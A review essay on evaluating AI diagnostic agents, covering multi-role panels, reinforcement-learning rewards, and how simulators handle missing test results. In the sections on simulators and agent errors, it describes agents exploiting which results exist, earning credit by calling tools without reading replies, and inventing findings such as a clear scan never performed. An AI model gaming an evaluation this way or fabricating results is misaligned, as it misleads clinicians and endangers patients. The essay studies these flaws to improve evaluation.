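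- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests a round, looking for those that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be equally informative, and vetoes expensive ones with a low yield.
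- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The roles debate the case and agree whether to question the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis. When they choose tests, an optional budget tracker, run as a separate call to a language model, estimates what the case has cost so far and what each proposed test would add. The roles see these estimates and can cancel any of the tests before ordering them. The remaining orders go to the Gatekeeper, the model that holds the patient's file, and the results start the next round.

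Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship have opposing roles. A test that might overturn the leading diagnosis often looks unnecessary to anyone who already believes that diagnosis, so a panel with only a cost-cutter could easily save money by closing cases too early. The limit of three tests per round makes the panel prioritize, but it doesn't limit the number of rounds.

The pricing also encourages the panel to question the patient before ordering tests. A visit costs $300 however many questions the agent asks, and it ends when the agent orders a test.

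One case shows how much a question can save. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI, a recording of the brain's electrical activity and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis noted in the first round that the timing suggested exposure to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitizers. The panel reached the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

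Nori and colleagues found this case among examples where the panel and plain o3 disagreed, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't a typical result. The patient was also simulated and answered a direct question truthfully. A real patient might have falsely said no, and the agent would then have had to decide whether to order the toxic alcohol panel anyway. In the other disagreements they read, plain o3 often seemed to choose reasonable tests for its current differential without looking for the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar.

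Over all 304 cases, the panel without a budget reduced o3's average cost from $7,850 to $4,735, while accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 81.9%. It is unclear how much of that saving came from the five roles, because the prompt for plain o3 told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, without mentioning cost. Aran's team obtained large savings from a sentence or two about economy. Giving plain o3 the same advice would better show what the debate adds.

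Discussion between roles is not enough by itself. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two other systems of this kind, MedAgents and MDAgents, both running on DeepSeek-V3. Neither was meaningfully better than DeepSeek-V3 alone. They averaged fewer than 2.5 turns a case and stopped before they had gathered enough information. MAI-DxO's advantage may therefore depend on assigning particular roles to challenge the diagnosis and question each test order.

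### What a tight budget leaves out

When Nori and colleagues gave the panel a budget, costs fell further, but accuracy also fell, and smaller budgets lowered it more. One setting cost $2,396 a case and was right 79.9% of the time. Compared with the panel that had no budget, it saved about $2,340 a patient and got about six more of the 304 cases wrong, or one extra error for every $117,000 saved. A difference of six cases could be chance. If it is real, whether the saving was worthwhile depends on how serious the missed diagnoses were. Accuracy doesn't measure this, since a missed cancer and a missed cold sore count equally.

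A budget is a crude substitute for weighing each test. Suppose an agent has a limit of $1,000 and has spent $900 when the results begin to suggest a clot in the lung. A $300 scan could save the patient's life, and its value doesn't depend on earlier spending, but the budget rules it out. The same limit would allow an agent to order several pointless blood tests for another patient. MAI-DxO's tracker leaves the decision to the panel, so the panel can at least keep an expensive test that matters.

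A low bill can also result from poor reasoning. Nori and colleagues describe a false economy in which weaker models often spent less because they considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one.

The cases used to test MAI-DxO could not show whether it would hold off on ordering tests when none were needed, because every patient had a serious or puzzling illness. None were healthy or had a harmless condition, and in the comparison by Aran's team, the models overspent most on simple visits from those kinds of patients.

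### Training in a simulated clinic

Prompts and panels leave the underlying model unchanged. Qiu and colleagues retrained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. An untrained agent can't experiment on patients, so they first built a simulated clinic called DiagGym, a language model trained on 114,239 hospital records from MIMIC-IV. When the agent requests a test, DiagGym generates a plausible result from the patient's background, the true diagnosis and the earlier results.

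The agent, DiagAgent, sees how the patient presented but not the diagnosis. It first imitates a small set of worked cases to learn the format. It then tries many different work-ups in DiagGym, each of which earns a reward with three parts:

R = λ₁ × (diagnosis reward) + λ₂ × (examination reward) + λ₃ × (turn reward)

The agent earns a diagnosis reward for a correct answer, an examination reward for relevant tests, and a turn reward for finishing in fewer turns. The researchers set the weights of the three rewards, λ₁ to λ₃. A test that doesn't change the diagnosis can still be worth ordering if it adds more to the examination reward than the extra turn takes away.

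Qiu and colleagues compared several ways of training the same models, using 750 MIMIC-IV cases. Their reference for each case was a sequence of tests that physicians had curated from the patient's real record. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average turns | Agent's tests that were in the reference | Reference tests that the agent ordered | Correct diagnoses |
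|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 18% | 9% | 17% |
| Imitating recorded work-ups | 8.0 | 38% | 51% | 45% |
| Diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 60% |
| Diagnosis and examination rewards | 5.5 | 46% | 47% | 61% |

The model that imitated recorded work-ups learned to order many tests and was right less than half the time. When rewarded for correct diagnoses, it used 44% fewer turns and was right more often. This is good evidence, at least in the simulator, that many tests in a typical record are not needed for the diagnosis.

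Adding the examination reward brought the agent closer to the reference, but it also added a turn. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. For Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice the size, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.7%. The examination reward may therefore help some models diagnose, but for the smaller one it mostly made the work-up more like the doctors'.

Matching the tests that doctors ordered is a doubtful goal for an agent meant to avoid low-yield tests. The average record used to train DiagGym contains 29 examinations, 26 of them laboratory tests. Some of those tests changed the patient's care, and others were routine for anyone admitted to that hospital. A score based on agreement with the doctors gives equal credit for both. It also counts a sensible test as a mistake if the doctors didn't order it.

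The same problem affects another comparison. Qiu and colleagues gave each model part of a real record and asked it to choose the next test. A choice counted as a hit if that test appeared anywhere in the rest of the record. The larger version of DiagAgent scored 68%, while commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 30%. This measure favors an agent that has learned which tests the Boston hospital orders for nearly everyone, whether or not those tests help.

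On cases from outside the Boston records, which included published case reports, outpatient notes and artificially generated cases, DiagAgent was right 63.8% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 60.1%. DiagAgent's accuracy was about the same as on the Boston records, but its F1 score, a combined measure of how well its tests matched the reference tests, fell from about 44% to 34%. Its ability to diagnose may have carried over to other settings better than its testing habits did. Some of the drop could also be because the reference tests came from different kinds of source.

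DiagAgent had an advantage in these full work-ups because it had trained in DiagGym, which supplied the test results for every model. It also used more tests than its rivals. Its larger version averaged 6.7 turns on the Boston cases, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models order too many tests, because the patients were different. Most of the visits that Aran's team studied needed no tests, according to the physician, whereas the patients in MIMIC-IV were ill enough for emergency or intensive care. A method that simply reduced testing would help with the first group but harm the second.

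The turn reward is also a poor measure of burden, because a blood count and a biopsy can each take one turn. It also doesn't reflect how urgently a patient needs treatment. In one case Qiu and colleagues describe, a woman had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and unstable circulation. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and then a pelvic ultrasound, which quickly confirmed the diagnosis. It did not call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons, the steps weighted most heavily in the physicians' marking scheme. Qiu and colleagues point out that they had trained it only to diagnose.

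### Rewarding informative evidence

Training can also reward tests for what their results contribute to the diagnosis, regardless of whether a doctor ordered them. Shen and colleagues' Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning favours sequences of tests whose results raise the log probability of the correct diagnosis.

Suppose an agent gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 20%. One test result raises it to 40%, the next raises it to 80%, and a third leaves it at 80%. If each test is scored by how much it increases the base-2 logarithm of this probability, the tests score 1 bit, 1 bit and 0 bits. Routine blood work that leaves the probability unchanged also scores 0, even if every doctor would have ordered it.

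A sensible test can still receive a negative score if it returns a misleading result. This matters less over many patients, because a test's average score equals its expected information gain if the model's probabilities are accurate. Inaccurate probabilities will lead training to favour tests whose value the model overestimates, as GPT-4 did with the test for cardiac ischaemia, over tests that are more informative.

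The score also doesn't penalise useless tests, because the total depends only on the agent's starting and final probabilities. The three scores in the example add up to log₂(0.80 / 0.20) = 2 bits, as would the scores for any other sequence that took the agent from 20% to 80%. A work-up with ten useless tests therefore gets the same total as one with none. To discourage useless tests, training has to penalise each test or limit the number of turns.

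Other researchers have focused on the examples a model learns from. Hsu and colleagues' MedAction filters an agent's work-ups, or trajectories, so that the model learns from only some of them. To discourage low-yield tests, a filter has to check the steps as well as the final diagnosis. Otherwise it would keep a work-up that reached the right diagnosis after a string of pointless scans, and the model would learn to order those scans too.

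Dai and colleagues' CDEG identifies the evidence that decides a case. In the invented thyroid case, that evidence would include the aching neck and the tender gland, so an evaluator could credit the agent for asking about pain even if the iodine scan later confirmed the diagnosis. Giving enough credit to tests that come back normal is difficult. When a patient seems to have indigestion, a normal ECG adds little support for that diagnosis, but a doctor may have been right to order it because a heart attack was possible.

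### Checking orders against guidelines

Professional guidelines provide a standard that doesn't depend on what one patient's doctor ordered. The American College of Radiology publishes Appropriateness Criteria, which rate imaging studies for particular clinical situations. Doctors vary considerably in how they order imaging, and researchers have developed a framework that aligns language models' recommendations with these criteria. An agent that uses such a guideline can match the patient to a listed situation and look up the rating instead of relying on its own sense of what is usual. However, the rating is only useful if the match is correct. If the agent classifies a headache with warning signs as an ordinary headache, it will find good reasons in the guideline not to order a scan that the patient needs.

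Models can already apply many of the rules against unnecessary care. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports on an Israeli study of six leading models. The researchers wrote hundreds of clinical scenarios based on the recommendations of Choosing Wisely, a campaign that the American Board of Internal Medicine founded to reduce low-value care. The models advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary ones in only 0.6%.

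This seems inconsistent with plans that cost three times as much as a physician's, but how the model is asked may explain the difference. A scenario written around a recommendation draws attention to the test in question, whereas an open request for a plan encourages the model to list everything that might be useful. If so, an agent that had to justify each test separately before ordering it might order fewer. Dr. Stewardship does something similar in MAI-DxO, although it focuses mainly on cost.

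The Israeli researchers found more unnecessary testing in cases where doctors disagree. The models recommended an ECG in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients who didn't need one, and a thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases where a small nodule had been found by chance. Swan reports that the rate of unnecessary recommendations for identical cases could range from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as any safeguard around it. The researchers have not yet established whether the models would be more likely to recommend an unnecessary test if a patient insisted on it.

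Following guidelines does not always mean fewer tests. The guidelines supported some of the extra orders in the plans that Aran's team priced. The physician had omitted these orders, and an agent designed only to match the physician's spending would have omitted them too.

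## What happens when the agent asks for data that do not exist?

An agent that follows a guideline may order a test that the patient's own doctor did not order. Hospital staff could run the test on a current patient, but in an evaluation built from old records, the case simulator has no result to return.

These gaps are common. Hsu and colleagues' 2,896 case reports contain 15,672 tests, about five per patient. The researchers consider this one of their method's main weaknesses, because doctors could reasonably have ordered many other tests. Hospital records contain more results, but most are from laboratory tests. The 863 hospital cases that Qiu and colleagues used to check their simulated clinic average 28 laboratory results and only two imaging reports, so an agent that requests an unusual scan will probably find nothing. In Nori and colleagues' pilot studies, both physicians and models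 often asked for details that the published case did not contain.

Doctors order tests for the diseases they suspect, so a patient's file has the most data on the steps that led to the recorded diagnosis. In the invented thyroid case, a doctor who recognised the tender gland straight away might never have ordered an iodine uptake test. An agent that requested one to rule out Graves' disease would then find no result, even though the request was reasonable.

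Evaluators also create gaps themselves. Dai and colleagues keep only the records from before treatment began, because later ones could reveal the diagnosis. The newer version of Hsu and colleagues' software reports a result as unavailable when it cannot match the agent's request to a test on file, even if the result is there under a name it failed to recognise.

### How simulators reply

Cases written from scratch also have gaps, because no author can prepare a result for every test an agent might order. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 333 clinician-written cases, each with up to 24 clinical tools. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new patients from a medical encyclopedia and a database of diseases and symptoms. The table compares the replies of these two simulators with those of the others.

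| Evaluation | Reply when there is no result on file | Can the agent tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A standard message that the information is unavailable | Yes |
| Hsu and colleagues | "Unavailable", with the blame put on equipment maintenance or a lack of staff | Yes, but the reason is made up |
| Nori and colleagues | A realistic synthetic finding | No |
| Tang and colleagues | "Normal" if the test has nothing to do with the disease, otherwise a plausible synthetic finding | No |
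| Fang and colleagues | Depends on the tool: "not available", a result marked as mocked, or a fixed default | Sometimes |
| Qiu and colleagues | A result from a model trained on hospital records, which also replaces the results that are on file | No |

### What "not available" gives away

Nori and colleagues first had their Gatekeeper return "Not Available" whenever the published case had no answer. They dropped this policy after the pilot studies because the reply implicitly revealed to the agent which requests departed from the original doctors' path, and it discouraged other valid ways of working up the case.

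An agent can learn a lot from a missing result. In an invented example, an agent thinks a patient has a 20% chance of cancer, and a biopsy result is on file for 90% of patients with cancer and 15% of patients without it. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 have cancer, and 180 of them have a biopsy on file. So do 120 of the 800 without cancer. That means 180 of the 300 patients with a biopsy on file have cancer, or 60%. Of the 700 without one, 20 have cancer, so a missing biopsy lowers the probability of cancer from 20% to about 3%.

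The agent learns this before reading the pathology report. Measured as in the earlier examples, the biopsy's existence alone provides about 0.30 bits of information, three times as much as the test in the first example. If the simulator doesn't charge for tests it cannot supply, an agent could narrow its differential cheaply by requesting each disease's confirmatory test in turn and seeing which results exist.

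None of this would work on a new patient. Ordering a biopsy, for example, doesn't change the probability that the patient has cancer. The file is informative only because someone compiled it after the original doctors had finished, so its contents reflect what they found.

How much the presence of a test result leaks about the diagnosis depends on the test. If a blood count is on file for 99% of patients with the disease and 98% of patients without it, its presence is almost no evidence of the disease. The leak is probably worst for specialised tests in published case reports, which describe the tests that mattered and leave out many of the rest.

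Hsu and colleagues' main prompt also instructs the agent to act on the leak. It lists the tests that have come back unavailable, forbids the agent to order them again, and says to "treat UNAVAILABLE tests as a reason to PIVOT your diagnostic direction". This is good advice within the evaluation, because a missing confirmatory test is evidence that the patient has something else. But it doesn't fit the explanation the agent receives. An out-of-service scanner is unavailable to patients with and without the disease, so an agent reasoning from that explanation should leave its probability at 20%.

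In a hospital, an agent with this habit could abandon a correct diagnosis because a machine had broken down. The habit would also make it hard to know how much of the agent's measured accuracy came from medical reasoning and how much from noticing what was missing. In a later prompt for reinforcement learning, the team dropped the explanation about equipment and stated that "UNAVAILABLE" means the test was not part of this case's work-up.

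Dai and colleagues use the same kind of reply, but with their rule against treating an unavailable test as normal. The rule covers only what the missing report would have said, so a model can still guess, correctly, that the original doctors never suspected the disease. An advantage of the policy is that every finding the agent receives about the patient comes from the case file, so its diagnosis doesn't rest on results that the simulator made up.

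An evaluator could reduce the leak by hiding some of the results that exist. If the simulator withheld half of the biopsies at random, "not available" would lower the probability of cancer to about 13% instead of 3%. But half of the patients with a biopsy would then lose the most useful evidence in their files, and the agent's accuracy would fall for reasons unrelated to its skill.

### Inventing the missing result

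Nori and colleagues chose to have the Gatekeeper generate a finding that fits the rest of the case when the requested data do not exist. The reply does not mark the finding as synthetic. An agent that investigates a case in an unusual way therefore gets a result at each step, as it would in a hospital, but it cannot tell which results came from the original work-up.

The Gatekeeper knows the final diagnosis when it writes these findings, so its replies could hint at it. Physicians checked 508 replies, both real and synthetic, for such hints, results from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the result, and decisive findings revealed before the agent had ordered the exact test for them. They flagged eight replies and found no leak.

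Finding no obvious leaks in 508 replies is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If an agent made 20 requests per case and leaks were independent, a rate of 0.6% would mean a leak in one case out of nine. The true rate may well be far lower, but the upper limit for synthetic replies alone is higher because they made up only part of the sample.

A review of this kind also can't establish that a synthetic result matches what the real test would have shown, because nobody ran the real test. Even when each reply is plausible, the replies as a whole may fit the diagnosis more consistently than real results would. Consider a test that is positive in 70% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If the probability of disease is 20% before the test, a positive result should raise it to 64% and a negative one should lower it to 8%. A simulator that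 always returned the likelier result would make the test perfect, with a positive result for every patient with the disease and a negative result for everyone else. The agent would then never face the false negatives that the real test would give in 30% of patients with the disease.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that some models make results too uniform. They gave several language models a patient's background and diagnosis, had them generate test results, and compared these with the real ones. The numbers from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, had less than a quarter of the variance of real results. DeepSeek-V3's estimated variance was much too high, but the margin of error was very wide. The researchers didn't test o4-mini, the model that runs the Gatekeeper, so its replies may be better or worse.

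Synthetic results also make errors in the reference diagnosis harder to detect. If the original doctors were wrong or missed a second disease, a real test might have shown it. A simulator that bases its results on their diagnosis will tend to produce one consistent with it, and the evaluation will mark an agent wrong for suspecting the disease the doctors missed.

### A trained model of the patient

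Qiu and colleagues argue that hospital records cannot support a full interactive evaluation, because missing results would keep interrupting the work-up. They instead use DiagGym, the simulated clinic described earlier, to generate every result the agent sees, even when a real one is on file. The agent therefore never receives a mix of real and invented results whose differences it might notice.

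Three physicians, each with more than ten years' experience, rated a random sample of 100 cases. In 95% of the cases, a majority judged the full series of generated results consistent. General-purpose and medical models not trained on the records did much worse, at 44% to 74%. This test was harder than filling only an occasional gap, as some simulators do, because a typical series contained around 40 results and one contradiction could make the whole series inconsistent.

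The automated check was much more lenient than the physicians, with the judge model, GPT-4o, passing 92% of the series from Qwen2.5-72B and the physicians passing 44%. GPT-4o rated all 863 cases and the physicians rated only 100, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. An evaluator who relies on a language model to approve synthetic findings may therefore accept many that a doctor would reject.

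Even the physicians' ratings leave the most important results unchecked. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing generated results with real ones, which they could do only for tests the patients had received. DiagGym's main purpose is to generate results for tests they hadn't received. A model trained on the tests doctors ordered learns from patients whom doctors had reason to test. Suppose 30% of the patients who got a particular scan had an abnormal result, but only 5% of everyone else would have. A model given only the patient's age and complaint might generate abnormal scans far too often for the second group. DiagGym is also given the diagnosis, history and earlier results, which should correct much of this error, but it cannot correct for anything the doctors noticed and didn't write down.

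DiagGym's data come from one hospital's emergency and intensive care patients, and the researchers acknowledge that this may bias the results. They also note that DiagGym models the text of medical records, not how diseases work. It has learned which results tend to appear together, so for an unusual combination of diseases it could generate results that no real patient would have.

### "Normal" and other defaults

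Tang and colleagues instruct their examiner, a language model that plays the laboratory, to answer "normal" for tests unrelated to the patient's disease. For relevant tests, it writes a plausible report. The simulated patient follows a similar rule and denies any symptom that doesn't belong to the disease.

This makes the patient much easier to diagnose than a real one. Real patients have findings unrelated to the illness that brought them in, such as old lung scars, slightly abnormal liver tests and headaches. Under the examiner's rule, an abnormal result always points towards the disease, so the agent never has to decide whether a finding is a coincidence and can order extra tests without risking a false alarm.

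Five clinicians reviewed 200 of these cases. They judged 93.5% realistic and found no leak in 99%, where a leak meant that the simulated patient or examiner directly disclosed the diagnosis. By this definition, a case would count as leak-free even if the patient's only abnormal results all pointed to one disease.

Tang and colleagues also ran the evaluation with three models in the roles of patient and examiner. The ranking of the 15 agents barely changed, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). However, all three simulators followed the same instructions, so testing whether the scores depend on the policy for missing results would require rerunning the same agents under a different policy.

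KlinikeBench handles missing data in several ways. A missing laboratory result may come back as "not available" or as a result marked as mocked, depending on which tool the agent used. Missing vital signs take fixed fallback values, and some questions about history, medicines or allergies return a default entry. For specialised studies, such as a recording of muscle activity, the simulator looks up one of 132 responses that a language model wrote in advance. Storing these responses ensures that every agent receives the same answer to the same request.

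The defaults are riskier because they look like observations. A fixed value is the same whatever disease the patient has, so it contains no information about the disease, but an agent has no reason to ignore it. If the default blood pressure is normal and the patient is supposed to be in shock, the patient will appear stable to the agent. A default of "no known allergies" would be worse in a real record, where a doctor might rely on it when prescribing. Two of the stored responses are that the study is not indicated, which reveals more than "not available" because the agent learns directly that its idea was wrong.

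Another problem with Fang and colleagues' scoring is that an agent passes the check on required tests by calling each required tool, even if the replies contain nothing useful. An agent that orders a scan and makes a diagnosis without seeing the result can therefore earn the same credit as one that reads it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't establish whether the data are clinically useful.

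### What agents do with a gap

In the evaluations by Nori, Tang, Qiu and their colleagues, the agent always gets what looks like a real result, so a high score is no evidence that it can handle a missing one. The other evaluations leave some results missing, but they mostly score the diagnosis and the choice of tests, so the evidence about how agents react to missing data is patchy and often indirect.

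An agent may ask for the same data again. During reinforcement learning, Hsu and colleagues found that their agent sometimes ordered an equivalent test under a different name, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They had a clinician review three models' work-ups of 100 difficult cases without knowing which model had produced each one. The clinician judged about 49% of tests redundant for the base model, 36% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 18% for the model they trained from the base model. These figures include repeats of tests that had already given a result, so the rate for unavailable tests alone could be higher or lower. Repeated orders waste turns in a simulator and can lead to extra needle sticks in a hospital.

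Agents can also get stuck. Hsu and colleagues trained a model only on ideal work-ups, in which every test returned an informative result. The model learned the format but faltered when a case departed from this ideal, and it diagnosed no better than the original model did with a structured prompt. Training on examples that included unavailable tests and inconclusive results worked better, although these examples also differed in other ways, such as which models had produced them.

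The agent may also make up the result, which is more dangerous. Hager and colleagues had to guard against models writing their own observations. Modern tool calls make this harder, but a model can still write in its final explanation that a scan was clear when nobody performed one. A program could catch many such inventions by flagging any finding in the explanation that has no source in the trajectory's observations.

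Treating a missing result as normal may be harder to spot, because the agent can do it without writing anything false. In the earlier worked example, a negative test lowers a 20% probability to 3%. If treatment is worthwhile above 10%, a patient with no result is still at 20% and should receive it, but an agent that reads the gap as a negative will withhold it. Dai and colleagues' rule forbids this, and the prompt for one of their comparison methods adds that missing information is not negative evidence. Their main results cover only accuracy and the number of turns, not how often the models followed these instructions.

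When the data do not exist, the agent should usually look for another way to answer the question and, if there isn't one, report what remains unknown. Agents often diagnose without doing either. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 117 wrong diagnoses by a Gemini 3 Flash agent, and it classified 59 as made while key evidence was still missing. The categories don't separate evidence the agent never requested from evidence it requested but could not get. In either case, an honest report would have described the diagnosis as provisional.

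Tang and colleagues scored agents on this kind of candour. To get full marks, an agent had to acknowledge its uncertainty, give a plan for checking the diagnosis and explain the risks to the patient. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5-mini, averaged 4 out of 10, and 12 scored below 3. The low scores were partly due to the instructions, which required a single, specific disease name as the diagnosis. None of the models were the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may be more candid. But evaluators who want agents to report missing data still need to give them a place to report it and award marks for doing so.

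### When a real test is pending, refused, unaffordable or elsewhere

A test result may be missing because the laboratory is still working on the sample, the patient refused the test, or the hospital does not own the machine. The software that connects the agent to the hospital should return the reason, since the right next step depends on it. It should also distinguish these cases from a failed search, in which the result exists under another name. An agent can reasonably retry a failed search once with the standard name of the test.

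Whatever the reason, the agent should begin by leaving its probabilities where they were. It can then work out whether the missing result would change what happens to the patient now. Suppose a woman arrives at a small hospital at night with chest pain and breathlessness, and the agent puts the chance of a clot in her lung at 30%. The usual test is a CT scan, but the nearest scanner is an hour away. The benefit of treating a clot is nine times the harm of treating someone without one, so the treatment threshold is 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

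An agent that assumed the missing scan was normal would send the patient home. One that had learned to switch to another diagnosis whenever a test was unavailable might start investigating pneumonia. A safe agent would tell the doctor that, even without the scan, the patient's probability of disease is well above the treatment threshold, and recommend discussing treatment now and arranging a transfer. Before recommending this, it would need to ask about her risk of bleeding, because a high risk would make treatment more harmful and raise the threshold.

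The agent could also suggest an ultrasound of her legs, where clots in the lung often start. Suppose that test is positive in 40% of patients with a clot in the lung and 4% of patients without one. A positive result would raise the probability of a clot in her lung to 81%, which might make the transfer less urgent. A negative result would lower it only to 21%, still far too high to send her home. The agent has to use the ultrasound's own likelihood ratios and must not treat a clear leg scan as a clear CT.

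If the patient can safely wait for a pending result, the agent should keep the case open and check again when the result is due. Hsu and colleagues forbid this in their prompt, which bans phrases such as "await" and "wait for". The ban keeps a simulation moving, but in a hospital it could lead an agent to order unnecessary tests or diagnose too early. If the patient goes home before the result arrives, the agent should make sure that a named person will receive it and act on it.

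If a patient refuses a test, someone should talk with them about it, preferably a doctor. The patient may be afraid of the scanner, may have misunderstood the risk, or may have decided after careful thought that the answer isn't worth the discomfort. The agent can help by explaining what will remain uncertain without the test and which other tests might be acceptable. It shouldn't keep ordering the test until the patient gives in, or treat the refusal as evidence that the disease is absent.

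A patient who cannot afford an MRI may be able to afford an X-ray and a return visit, and hospital staff may know of financial help that is missing from the agent's information. If the test still isn't done, the record should list cost as the reason, because the next doctor might otherwise assume that a colleague judged the test unnecessary.

The agent's final report should name each important test that is missing, why it is missing, which diagnosis remains possible as a result, and who is responsible for following it up. For the woman with chest pain, this could be a single line: "Clot in the lung not excluded; no CT on site; transfer requested at 02:10; night registrar to review on arrival." A doctor who read only "chest pain, probably muscular" would not know that the CT had not been done.

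## What mistakes do agents make in gathering and weighing evidence?

An agent can reach the wrong diagnosis even when every result it needs is on file, because it never requests the decisive test or because it misjudges the result. Hager and colleagues documented many such errors in 2024, using models that now look weak, and later studies show which of these errors persist in newer models.

### The abdominal pain cases

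Hager and colleagues' dataset, MIMIC-CDM (clinical decision-making), contains the hospital cases of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis), 538 had pancreatitis and 257 had diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Standard tests distinguish the four diseases well, and the researchers included only patients whose files contained a physical examination, laboratory results and abdominal imaging.

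The model began with the patient's history and had to request any other information. The software returned the full physical examination, but only the blood tests and scans that the model named. When a result was missing, the software prompted the model for an alternative. The case ended when the model gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

Three general-purpose versions of Llama 2 went through this loop. Averaged over the four diseases, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed correctly 46% of the time, OASST 55% and WizardLM 54%. When given the whole file, they scored 11 to 13 points higher. Four hospital doctors who read 80 of the complete files averaged 89%, at least 16 points better than any model given the same files. The doctors did not go through the loop, so there is no human score for gathering the evidence.

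The models often failed to request what the guidelines called for. All four guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step, but WizardLM requested one for only 64% of patients. OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test, the main blood test for pancreatitis, for 57% of the patients who had the disease, and it diagnosed 44% of them correctly. The patients' own doctors had ordered the test every time. The models' treatment plans also fell short of the guidelines. Even when they correctly diagnosed diverticulitis, they rarely recommended surgery for patients with a perforated bowel.

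The models also interpreted laboratory results poorly. The researchers showed each model a laboratory value beside its normal range and asked whether the value was low, normal or high. The best model recognised 77% of the high values and the worst recognised 24%, when guessing would have scored about 33%. Diagnostic accuracy also changed with the wording of the request. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points and raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7 points.

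### What newer models have changed

Several members of the same group have since built a larger test, described in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026). It uses 10,000 hospital cases covering 19 diagnoses, including heart attack, pneumonia and urinary infection. The agent starts with little more than the patient's main complaint and has to request even the history. The larger models, from the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families, diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly. However, the prompt listed the 19 possible diagnoses, whereas Hager and colleagues gave their models no list.

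Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, tested newer open models on the original abdominal cases. Their agent, DxEvolve, writes a short note after each practice case about what to look for and which tests helped, and it can look up these notes when diagnosing a new patient. On the 80 cases that the doctors had read, the best version scored 90.4%, against the doctors' 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The agent had to request the information in the file, which the doctors were given in full, but it also had notes from more than 2,000 other patients at the same hospital, all with one of the same four diseases.

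The table sets the 2024 findings beside later ones.

| Finding in the Llama 2 models | Later models |
|---|---|
| Physical examination requested for 64% to 98% of patients | 92% to 100% (Schwethelm and colleagues) |
| Recommended blood tests often missed | Nearly complete for the best model, still poor for others (Schwethelm and colleagues) |
| A badly formed request every two to four patients | About one every six to 32 patients for the larger models, calculated from the rates in Schwethelm and colleagues |
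| Diagnosis often better with one type of test result than with all of them | Best with all of them, for Llama 3 8B (Shen and colleagues) |
| Low and high laboratory values misread | Not retested in these studies |
| Accuracy dependent on the order of the findings | Not retested in these studies |

The fourth row shows a clear reversal. With no special training, the small Llama 3 model that Shen and colleagues used was right 54% of the time from the history alone, 67% with two types of test result added and 77% with all three. The last two rows are harder to judge. A leading model of late 2026 can very probably tell whether 245 is above a range that ends at 200, but it may not give a high value the right weight.

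Models have improved unevenly at following the required format. Ren and colleagues had to leave two medical models, MedGemma and Clinical Camel, out of the stepwise test because the models often broke the format or requested actions that did not exist. Both could still diagnose from a complete file, so a model that knows a lot of medicine can't necessarily run a work-up.

### Not asking for the decisive evidence

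Long and colleagues measured the ability to obtain evidence separately from the ability to reason about it. They took 200 cases from each of five sources, which ranged from medical exam questions to reports of rare diseases, and broke every case into single facts. An agent's information coverage rate is the share of those facts that it uncovers:

coverage = facts uncovered / all facts in the case

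They ran ten models through the cases twice, once with all the facts supplied and once with up to 16 turns to collect them. These are the averages over the five sources for six of the models:

| Model | Correct with all facts supplied | Facts uncovered | Correct when collecting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 44% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 40% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 56% | 47% |
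| Meditron3-8B | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 50% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 53% | 27% |

GPT-5-mini diagnosed more accurately than DeepSeek-V3.2 when it was given all the facts. When it had to gather them itself, it uncovered fewer and diagnosed less accurately. Extra medical training made Meditron3-8B slightly better than its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, at diagnosing from a full file but much worse at asking questions, so it scored half as high.

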